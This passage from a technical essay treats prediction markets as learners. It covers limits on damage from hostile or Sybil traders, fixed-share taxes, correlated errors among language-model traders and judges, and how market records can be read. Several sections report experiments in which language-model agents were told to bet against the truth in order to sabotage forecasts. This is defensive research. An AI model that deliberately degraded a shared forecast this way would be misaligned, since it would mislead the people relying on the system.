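L ≤ L_rest + ln(1/(1 − w))

where L is the market's total log loss and L_rest is the group's. L_rest is also the loss that the market would have had without the hostile trader, because that trader's bets change the others' wealth by a common factor and leave their relative weights alone.

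Suppose a hostile trader with 10% of the wealth reports 0 while the other traders forecast 0.8. The price is 0.72. If the event occurs, the market's extra loss is ln(0.8/0.72), or 0.105, and the hostile trader is bankrupt. If the hostile trader had reported 0.4 instead, the extra loss would be only 0.051, but the trader would still have 5.3% of the wealth, enough to add another 0.054 later.

A trader could forecast honestly until it held 90% of the wealth and then start lying. To get there, it must reduce the market's total loss by ln 9, or 2.20. It can then add 2.30, so the net damage is still 0.105, but the whole 2.30 may fall in one round. For example, if the others forecast 0.8 and this trader reports 0, the price is 0.08.

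A similar limit holds for budgeted traders in an LMSR market, where a trader's profit is b times the amount by which it reduces the log loss. Abernethy and colleagues (2014) prove in *Information Aggregation in Exponential Family Markets* that an uninformed trader can raise the log loss by at most its initial budget divided by b. With b at 100, a trader with a budget of 10 can add at most 0.1.

Other learners may lack this protection. *Malicious Experts versus the multiplicative weights algorithm in online prediction* (Bayraktar, Poor and Zhang, 2020) studies a learner with absolute loss, a fixed learning rate and two experts. One expert is honest and is right in, for example, 80% of rounds. The other knows every outcome and tries to increase the learner's loss. Suppose the learner halves an expert's weight after each error. The malicious expert can lie whenever it holds 1/2 of the total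 weight and, once its share drops to 1/3, tell the truth until a mistake by the honest expert restores its share. The learner then loses 0.227 per round on average, compared with 0.2 for the honest expert. The extra loss reaches 267 over 10,000 rounds and keeps growing at that rate. A learning rate that shrinks over time limits the extra loss to about 118 over the same period, and the average extra loss per round tends to zero.

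The Kelly bound holds the other traders' reports fixed, so it doesn't cover damage done by changing those reports. If the others make half-Kelly bets, which amounts to moving their beliefs halfway towards the price, the hostile report of 0 lowers the price to 0.65 instead of 0.72. The extra loss is then 0.20, almost twice the limit.

The bound also applies only to forecasts, not to actions. If a program acts only when the price is above 0.75, a fall from 0.8 to 0.72 adds little log loss but stops the program from acting. An auction for actions can also fail in ways unrelated to log loss, as when steps with a single buyer shut down the translation network.

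### Fresh money and many names

A hostile trader gains nothing by splitting its wealth among several names, because the bound depends on their combined share. The bound weakens if the market gives every newcomer a new stake. If ten honest traders hold one unit each and an attacker registers 90 names with one unit each, the bound rises to 2.30. If a bankrupt attacker can keep returning with a fresh 10% of the wealth, each return adds 0.105 to the bound, and a hundred returns add 10.5. The Hayek machine doesn't create money for new components, because each one's capital comes from its parent.

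*Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits* (Resnick and Sami, 2008) applies the budget idea to websites that recommend products from users' ratings. Its algorithm caps the harm a user's next rating can do at the net good the user's earlier ratings have done plus a small allowance of c/n. An attacker with n identities can therefore do at most c in total damage, not counting any effect on how later ratings are used.

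This protection makes the system ignore part of what honest newcomers know. The information lost per honest user grows with log(n/c), and Resnick and Sami prove that every method with the same guarantee must lose about this much in the worst case. With c at 1, preparing for a million fake identities instead of a thousand doubles the loss, and no useful system can withstand an unlimited number of them.

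*Deliberative Curation* (2026), a protocol for AI agents that maintain a shared knowledge base, has the same weakness. It limits the influence of each new identity, but enough new identities together can outweigh the established agents, so it also needs measures such as rate limits. A designer who creates every component in a program can control how many there are.

### When the best component changes

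The wealth transfers that take influence away from a bad component can also do so to one that later becomes the best. Suppose traders A and B start with equal wealth, and in each of the first 100 rounds A gives a probability of 0.6 to whatever happens and B gives it 0.4. A's wealth relative to B's grows by a factor of 1.5 per round, so after 100 rounds B holds about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ of the total. If the two then swap roles, B needs another 100 rounds to catch up. Over the 200 rounds, the market's total log loss is 40.5 nats higher than that of a forecaster that followed A and then B.

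A tax prevents such extreme concentration. After each round, every trader pays a fraction α of its wealth, and the market divides the proceeds equally among all N traders:

new w_i = (1 − α) v_i + α/N

where v_i is the trader's wealth after the bets pay out. Learning theorists call this rule fixed share, and Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth introduced it for tracking the best expert. With a 1% tax, B still has about 1.5% of the wealth after the first 100 rounds and holds more than half within ten rounds of the swap. A bound in *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (2013) limits the extra loss over the 200 rounds to 8.0, compared with 40.5 for the untaxed market.

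If the best trader never changes, a 1% tax over 10,000 rounds with two traders only raises the guaranteed limit on loss beyond that trader's, from 0.69 to about 101. The tax also funds hostile traders. With ten traders, each receives 0.1% of the total wealth every round. A hostile trader that knew the outcomes and always bet against them could then add about 0.001 to the loss each round, or 10 over 10,000 rounds, compared with 0.105 in total without the tax. The designer therefore has to choose between quick recovery and a firm limit on sabotage.

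Hedge can use the same tax on its weights. Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2012), in *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)*, bound the regret of this taxed version against a changing sequence of experts. With 10 experts and 10,000 rounds, if the best expert changes nine times, the bound is about 715, or 0.07 per round. They also show that giving every expert a minimum weight works almost as well as the tax.

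Fractional Kelly betting also keeps wealth dispersed, without a tax. In a simulation by Beygelzimer and colleagues with λ at 0.2, wealth after 150 rounds was spread more evenly than it would have been under Bayes' rule. Each round's influence on the price fell by about 4% with every later round, so it halved after 17 rounds.

### The effective number of forecasters

Moving wealth between components can't help much if they all make the same mistakes. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, all ten traders in the LMSR market were copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model. They bet on TruthfulQA questions, each with one right and one wrong answer. The average correlation between the errors of any two honest copies was 0.70.

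A standard formula from survey sampling converts this figure into an effective number of independent forecasters. If N forecasters have errors of equal variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average error is σ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N. Independent forecasters would achieve the same variance with only

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

members. With N at 10 and ρ at 0.70, this is about 1.4. As N grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, so even a thousand copies would be worth only 1.43. In the experiment, raising the number of agents from 5 to 40 left accuracy between 66% and 70%.

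Panels of language models that judge other models' outputs also make correlated errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), all nine judges were wrong together on 5.1% of items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item in the whole set. *SynthAVE* (2026), which uses judges to check product data, reports correlations of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compares small open models with frontier models from several companies.

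| Group | Members | Mean error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of Llama 3.1 8B | 10 | 0.70 | 1.4 |
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues: five small open models, two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues: six frontier and five open models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

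The effective number measures redundancy, not accuracy. On one test of 400 items, a majority vote of the three frontier models was right 93.3% of the time. The mixed group of 11 had a much higher effective number but scored 91.5%, because its weaker members were often wrong. The panel in *SynthAVE* outperformed each of its judges, although its effective number was only 2.6. The formula describes an unweighted average of equally correlated errors, so it is only a rough guide to a market that weights traders by wealth.

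### Preference tuning and mixed models

Copies of one model share all their training, so some correlation between them is inevitable. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* attributes much of it to preference tuning, which trains a model to favour the answers that raters prefer. The study compared published versions of the same models before and after direct preference optimization, a common form of this training.

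| Model | Correlation before | Correlation after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3, 8 billion parameters | 0.56 | 0.80 | 64.4% | 66.7% |
| Tulu 3, 70 billion parameters | 0.47 | 0.75 | 67.9% | 78.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, tuned at Princeton | 0.18 | 0.64 | 54.3% | 58.8% |

The Princeton result is the least informative because the untuned model was close to guessing, and independent guesses are uncorrelated. The Tulu results are better evidence that preference tuning makes copies more alike. But this also means that a single model gives the same answer more consistently, which isn't necessarily harmful. The larger Tulu model became ten percentage points more accurate as its correlation rose. Correlation also depends on the sampling temperature, which controls how random the answers are. Raising it from 0.3 to 1.0 in the tuned Llama model lowered the correlation from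 0.85 to 0.54 and barely changed accuracy.

Hossain and colleagues did not find the same effect when they trained three open models with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. The mean error correlation fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153. They compared different models and prompts, while the monoculture study compared copies of one model, so the results are compatible. Preference tuning may make a model repeat itself without making it more like other models.

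Mixing models lowers the correlation. Across four families of small models, the monoculture study found an average correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between different models. It measured these correlations on agents working alone, so they don't show how accurate a mixed market would be. Giving ten copies of one model different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44. Accuracy rose from 70.4% to 73.2%, a change within the margin of error.

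Using models from different companies may not reduce the correlation between them. In tests by Hossain and colleagues, frontier models from different providers had an average correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among three Gemini models. The correlation between frontier models and small open models was only 0.07.

### Markets against debate

The monoculture study also replaced some of the ten agents with hostile ones instructed to identify the truth and bet against it. It compared the market with a debate in which agents answered, read one another's reasoning and answered again. An honest agent working alone scored 70.2%.

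| Honest agents | Hostile agents | Market | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 67.6% | 74.0% |
| 5 | 5 | 59.2% | 67.3% |
| 2 | 8 | 58.8% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 9 | 59.6% | 44.0% |

The study also reports a score of 67.6% for an all-honest market, and two other all-honest runs scored 68.0% and 70.4%. Adding nine more copies of the agent brought no visible benefit, though the margins of error, which reach six points, are too wide to conclude that the market was worse than one agent.

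Debate did better when most agents were honest and worse when most were hostile. A plausible reason for the market's resilience is that wealth carried over between questions, so hostile agents that bet on wrong answers had less to spend later, but the experiment did not isolate this effect. Each trial also had only 50 questions, and 59.6% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing between two answers.

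The traders' betting rule weakens the comparison further. They used a rule of thumb that set each stake by the gap between confidence and price. At a confidence of 0.8 and a price of 0.6, they staked a fifth of their wealth, whereas a Kelly bettor would stake half. The traders also stated confidence between 0.9 and 1.0 almost regardless of how accurate they were, so the size of a bet was a poor guide to whether it was right.

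In another test, the hostile agents skipped a bet whenever the price of the true answer was above 0.65. They skipped 44% of their trades, and accuracy with nine hostile agents rose from 58.4% to 75.2%. The study calls this self-deterrence, but the experiment's code imposed the rule, using the true answer to do so. A saboteur willing to lose money would have no reason to follow it. The result shows that a market improves when saboteurs stay out, but not whether high prices would keep them out.

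Debate can also fail when none of the models is hostile. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, Kota (2026) had three different models determine the outcomes of 1,189 past events from the same retrieved documents. A confidence-weighted vote was right 83.4% of the time, the best single model 82.4%, and a debate about 76%. Kota attributes the debate's result to confident but mistaken models leading correct ones to change their answers. The vote involved no prices or wealth, so its advantage came from keeping the answers independent, which a market with visible prices doesn't fully do.

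### Fifteen models and negative weights

The combination rule can matter more when a crowd contains many different models. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) collected forecasts from 15 language models on 254 yes-or-no questions from Manifold, a play-money prediction market. The fairest test covers the 94 questions whose answers became known after all the models' training data ended. The table gives Brier scores (average squared error, lower is better).

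| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Plain average of 15 models | 0.313 |
| Neural network | 0.264 |
| Always forecasting 0.5 | 0.250 |
| Logistic regression | 0.241 |

The plain average did worse than a constant forecast of 0.5. Logistic regression, which learns a weight for each model from earlier questions, did slightly better than the constant. Part of its gain over the average may come from making less extreme forecasts. But that alone would not change how statements are ranked, and the regression ranked true statements above false ones 63% of the time, compared with 50% for the average. Still, it beat the average on only 46 of the 94 questions.

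Nine of the 15 models received negative weights, so a higher forecast from one of them lowered the combined forecast. A Kelly market with only the original 15 traders can't reproduce this, because its price is an average whose weights are never negative. The designer could pair each model with a mirror trader that reports 1 − p when the model reports p. If the mirror trader became richer than the model, the market would in effect give the model a negative weight.

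Some of the models may have seen the answers to the training questions, which would also have been a problem for a market. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked second of the 15 models on the initial set of 208 questions but ninth on the 94 clean ones, while Llama 3.1 8B rose from fourteenth to sixth. Models would therefore have earned wealth on the older questions through memory as well as forecasting skill. The human traders on Manifold did much better than the models. Their prices on the 208 questions in August 2025, when the most recent training data ended, had a Brier score of 0.132, compared with 0.266 for the models' average.

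### Errors that move no wealth

A Kelly market learns only when its traders disagree. If they all report the same probability, the price equals that probability and all bets are zero, so no wealth changes hands whatever the outcome. If ten traders all give 0.9 to events that occur half the time, the market's average log loss stays at 1.204 per round, compared with 0.693 for a forecast of 0.5.

If an eleventh trader that always reports 0.5 joins with 1% of the wealth, it gains on the others by an average factor of exp(0.511) per round and typically matches their combined wealth after about nine rounds. The market's total loss can never exceed the newcomer's by more than ln 100, or about 4.6, however correlated the other ten are. A market can therefore correct a large, correlated majority if it contains at least one better forecaster and the answers keep arriving, although the majority sets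 the price before the first answers arrive.

The ten copies of Llama included no such dissenting component, and adding more copies could not provide one. Adding a component that makes different errors, even a crude one such as a constant forecast or a historical average, gives the market something to learn from. A useless component does little harm if it starts with little wealth. With 1% of the total, it can add at most about 0.01 to the total log loss.

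## What can be read from prices, wealth and trades?

A market leaves three records of how a learner reached its forecast: the price, each component's wealth and the list of trades. These are familiar quantities, but whether they make a market easier to interpret than the weights of a neural network depends on what we can infer from each one.

### The price as an average belief

In a market of Kelly bettors, the price is exactly the wealth-weighted average of the components' probabilities. In *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, Manski (2004) showed that prices don't have this meaning in general. Like the traders with linear utility described earlier, his traders stake their whole budgets on whichever side looks underpriced. If budgets are unrelated to beliefs, the price π equals the share of traders whose belief is above π, and the mean belief can lie anywhere between π²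 and 2π − π². In October 2002, a contract on Saddam Hussein's removal from power by June 2003 traded at 0.75. Under Manski's assumptions, three quarters of the traders thought Hussein's removal was more than 75% likely, but their mean belief could have been anything from 0.56 to 0.94.

Two groups of four traders with equal budgets show how this happens.

| Beliefs | Manski's price | Kelly price |
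|---|---|---|
| 0.76, 0.76, 0.76, 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| 0.99, 0.99, 0.99, 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.93 |

In both groups, three traders spend their budgets on the event at 0.75 and the fourth spends its budget against it at 0.25, so the orders match. The price doesn't depend on how far each belief is from it, so we can't use it to tell how much the traders disagree. The range of possible mean beliefs is narrow when the price is extreme (0.90 to 1.00 at a price of 0.95) and wide when the price is in the middle (0.25 to 0.75 at a price of 0.5).

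Wolfers and Zitzewitz replied in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* (2006) that Manski had picked the most extreme case. If traders have logarithmic utility, the market settles at the Kelly price, which equals the unweighted mean belief if wealth and beliefs are unrelated. With other common levels of risk aversion, a trader's order is roughly proportional to the gap between belief and price, provided the gap is no more than 10 to 20 percentage points. When they spread beliefs evenly over a range of 10 percentage points, the price was typically within one point of the mean.

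Wolfers and Zitzewitz also looked at the 2004 US presidential election. On its eve, a contract on George W. Bush's re-election cost 0.55, and polls found that 62% of people thought he was more likely to win. They tried several utility functions and several shapes for the distribution of beliefs, and in each case the mean belief that fitted both figures was close to 0.55. But this is an easy case, because prices near 0.5 tend to be closest to the mean belief.

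The two positions are compatible. For the earlier pair of traders, with beliefs of 0.99 and 0.5, the price ranges from 0.50 to 0.91 depending on their utility function. For beliefs of 0.8 and 0.7, the same utility functions give prices between 0.70 and 0.75. The choice of betting rule therefore matters a lot when components disagree strongly, which is also when a designer is most likely to want an explanation.

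This uncertainty is easier to remove in a learner than in a human market. Nobody knows how human traders feel about risk, but the designer of a learner can make every component a Kelly bettor. Manski suggests asking people for their probabilities directly instead of inferring them from prices, and a program can easily do this by listing its components' forecasts. The list also shows how much the components disagree, which can't be read from the price alone.

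Marginal Revolution's *More on what Prediction Markets Mean* (2004) calls Manski's paper "something of a red herring" because a price can predict well without being the traders' average belief. This is a fair defence of markets as forecasters, but it doesn't explain how the components' views produced a particular price.

A price from an automated market maker is even harder to interpret because it also depends on the market maker's settings. *A Decomposition of Forecast Error in Prediction Markets* (Dudík, Lahaie and colleagues) splits the error in such a price into three parts, only one of which comes from the traders' noisy information. *Belief Aggregation with Automated Market Makers* (Sethi and Vaughan, 2015) studies risk-averse traders who return to an LMSR market until the price settles. In one example, two traders with budgets of 10 assign an event probabilities of 0.2 and 0.9, and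 the market opens at 0.6 with the liquidity parameter b set to 10. The price settles at 0.59 if the pessimist trades first and at 0.58 if the optimist does.

Sethi and Vaughan found that the final price is close to a weighted average of the traders' beliefs and the opening price, with each belief weighted by the trader's budget and the opening price by the market maker's greatest possible loss. Here that loss is 9.16, so the approximation gives 0.57, and the opening price has 31% of the weight. The designer sets the opening price, so a large part of the final price reflects the designer's choice rather than the traders' beliefs.

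### Wealth as a record of accuracy

In a Kelly market with no taxes or new money, a component's wealth shows exactly how much less log loss it has had than the market. Hedge's weights contain the same information, so it isn't unique to markets.

Raw wealth exaggerates differences in forecast quality. If one component's log loss is 0.01 lower per round than another's, the first will be about 22,000 times as rich after 1,000 rounds, although their forecasts are nearly equally good. The logarithm of wealth is a better guide, but it can still mislead in at least three situations.

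A rich component may be redundant. Suppose A and an exact copy of A each hold 45% of the wealth and forecast 0.8, while C holds 10% and forecasts 0.3. The price is 0.75. Without A it would be 0.71, because the copy would take over most of A's influence, and without C it would be 0.80. Removing C therefore changes the price more than removing A, even though A has more than four times as much wealth. *Budget Constraints in Prediction Markets* (Dudík, Devanur and colleagues, 2015) gives conditions under which two traders with the same beliefs move a market maker's price as far as one trader with their combined budget. When these conditions hold, we can't tell from the price whether a view came from one component or from several copies.

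A component that rarely bets may look unimportant if judged by its wealth. Suppose the price is always 0.5, and a specialist too small to affect it bets in 10 of 1,000 rounds, each time assigning probability 0.9 to the actual outcome. Its wealth grows by a factor of 357. An equally small generalist that assigns 0.505 to the actual outcome in every round grows its wealth by a factor of about 21,000, although each forecast is barely better than the price. Rent makes the problem worse in *Economy of Minds*, where agents pay it whether or not they act, so a long wait can bankrupt a useful specialist.

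A component may also be wealthy through luck. Suppose 1,000 components bet on a fair coin at a price of 0.5, each reporting a probability of 0.6 or 0.4 at random. After 20 rounds, the luckiest has typically been right 17 times and has 11 times its starting wealth. A component that is right 60% of the time, and bets equally cautiously, typically has only 1.5 times its starting wealth. More data solves this problem. After 1,000 rounds, the luckiest guesser has roughly what it started with, while the skilled component has multiplied its wealth by several hundred million.

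### Who gets the credit for a trade

A market scoring rule scores each trade by subtracting the old forecast's score from the new one's. These scores add up exactly to the total improvement from the opening forecast to the final one, but the credit each trader gets depends on the order of the trades.

Suppose an LMSR market with b at 100 opens at 0.5, and two traders hold the same evidence, which puts the probability at 0.8. The first moves the price to 0.8. The second agrees with that price and does not trade. If the event occurs, the first earns 100 ln(0.8/0.5), or 47.00, and the second earns 0. Reversing the order in which they arrived would swap these payments without changing either trader's information.

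We could instead remove each trader in turn and see how much worse the final forecast gets. Here both traders would score zero, because either could replace the other. The Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a joint gain, avoids both results by averaging each trader's contribution over every possible order of arrival.

| Method | First trader | Second trader |
|---|---|---|
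| Market scoring rule | 47.00 | 0 |
| Removing one trader at a time | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley value | 23.50 | 23.50 |

When the traders' information is complementary, the error reverses, and the first trader earns less than its Shapley value while the second earns more. In the earlier market on whether two coins both landed heads, each trader had seen one coin, and the Shapley value would give each 28.12. The first honest trader expected to earn 21.58 and the second 34.66.

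A learner can calculate Shapley values more easily than a human market can, because it can rerun its components in a different order. With 20 components there are over a million possible groups, but a random sample of orders gives a good estimate. A designer can also shuffle the trading order every round. A component's average payment is then its average Shapley value, provided the forecast depends only on which components have traded so far, not their order. *Shapley values II* (Sempere, 2020) describes ways of measuring forecasters' Shapley values in prediction markets and tournaments.

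Shapley values have their own weakness with copies. If the first trader in the example enters twice, the three identical traders get 15.67 each, so the duplicated one collects 31.33 in total instead of 23.50. Sempere also outlines an impossibility theorem for dividing credit. It is similar to Arrow's theorem, which proves that no method of ranking options by votes can meet a short list of reasonable conditions.

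Final holdings are an even less reliable record than payments. Sethi and Vaughan point out that a pessimist can end up with more contracts than an optimist with the same budget, if the pessimist bought early at lower prices. Only the direction of a holding is safe to interpret. A trader's belief is above the final price if its final holding is positive, and below it if the holding is negative. Even this assumes honest trading, since a bluffer may hold a position it plans to reverse.

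### Prices as gradients

The prices discussed so far are forecasts. In a market for goods, a price can instead measure how much an intermediate product contributes to the final one. *Competitive Markets as Distributed Backprop* (Wentworth, 2018) compares such prices with backpropagation, the standard method of training neural networks. Backpropagation starts at a network's output and works backwards, using the chain rule from calculus to find how much a small change in each internal quantity would change the output.

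Wentworth's example is a chain of three firms that turn natural gas into ethylene, ethylene into plastic and plastic into food containers. Each firm takes prices as given and buys input until one more unit would add only as much revenue as it costs. The price of the input therefore equals the price of the output times the derivative of output with respect to input. If the firms' outputs are √gas, 9 × ethylene and √plastic, the chain starts with 16 units of gas, and a container costs 1, the other prices can be calculated by working backward from plastic to ethylene to gas.

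| | Gas | Ethylene | Plastic | Containers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | 16 | 4 | 36 | 6 |
| Price | 0.094 | 0.75 | 0.083 | 1 |

The price of ethylene is 9 × 0.083, and the price of gas is that result times 1/8, the derivative of √gas at 16. Backpropagation would calculate the same numbers for these three steps.

Layers of a neural network can take the place of the firms if their outputs, like quantities of goods, are never negative. The price of each internal signal is then the derivative of the network's objective with respect to that signal. A layer that adjusts its weights to increase its profit at these prices makes the same adjustment as gradient descent with backpropagation. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh extend the calculation to markets with many goods, where a component calculates its offers by multiplying the prices of its outputs by the derivatives of its production function.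 They expect this to allow simpler and more specialised components but have not tested it.

Such a price therefore explains no more than a gradient does. The ethylene price of 0.75 is correct only for small changes. If all 4 units disappeared, multiplying them by the price would give a loss of 3 containers, but the actual loss would be 6. A price of 0.75 on a network's internal signal also does not show what the signal represents.

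The equality also requires equilibrium and firms too small to influence prices. Wentworth describes markets out of equilibrium as following an unusual variant of gradient descent. The auctions for the right to act don't meet these conditions in general. Their bids also estimate the value of a whole state, not the effect of a small change in one part of it.

Profits in a forecasting market have a similar interpretation. Luo and colleagues prove that, in the wagering mechanism that recovers Bayesian model averaging, a component's net payment is

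−w_i × ∂L/∂w_i

where w_i is its wager and L is the log loss of the combined forecast. Kelly bettors receive the same payment when total wealth is 1. In the earlier Kelly market with two traders, trader A gained 0.167 in the first round, so raising A's weight by 1% would have lowered the loss by about 0.0017. This is useful for finding out which component helped on a given question, but a learner without a market can calculate the same derivative.

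### Evidence from experiments

In WALLA, language models stake more when they expect to beat the others, so their wagers provide one test of whether market quantities mean what the theory implies. Luo and colleagues found that the learned wagers correlated positively with the models' actual advantage. The medical model Aloe placed the largest average wager on medical exam questions and was the most accurate model on them, and the same was true of Gemma 2 on general knowledge questions.

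On individual questions, however, a simpler signal, confidence, ranked the models better. Confidence is calculated from each model's own predicted probabilities, without any training or payments. The table gives the rank correlation between each signal and the quality of the models' forecasts, multiplied by 100.

| Test | WALLA I wagers | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 24.2 | 43.6 |
| MMLU | 45.1 | 63.2 |
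| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 44.9 | 67.0 |
| PubMedQA, one model sees the abstract | 28.1 | 46.3 |

Wagers did better in BayesX, where the informed copy was the least confident one. A wager also has a definite scale, since it estimates how far a model's score will exceed the baseline. But a small neural network computes the wager from the model's internal state, so the wager doesn't show why the score should be higher.

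*Economy of Minds* uses wealth curves to trace which agents survived. In one task, agents tuned how a chip performs the calculations of an image-recognition network and earned money by setting new efficiency records. The curves for three parts of that network show some families of agents growing rich and reproducing while others went bankrupt. Because the system selects agents by wealth, the curves accurately record the selection process but can't confirm that it selected the right agents. A falling curve may also mean either that an agent did bad work or that it did no work and still paid rent.

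The designers had to read the agents' prompts to explain why some agents did better. In the financial research test, they added a generalist with access to every tool. It multiplied briefly, then shrank back to a single agent, while two groups of specialists grew to between five and eight agents each. *Economy of Minds* attributes this difference to the prompts. The specialists had developed precise rules for narrow jobs, while the generalist had accumulated broad, diluted instructions. The designers could tell from the population counts which agents to examine, but they could interpret the agents' instructions because these were in English.

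Neither set of experiments measured whether the market's records helped anyone understand or debug the learner. Researchers could test this by planting a faulty component in a market and in a Hedge learner built from the same parts, then comparing how long engineers take to find it in each.
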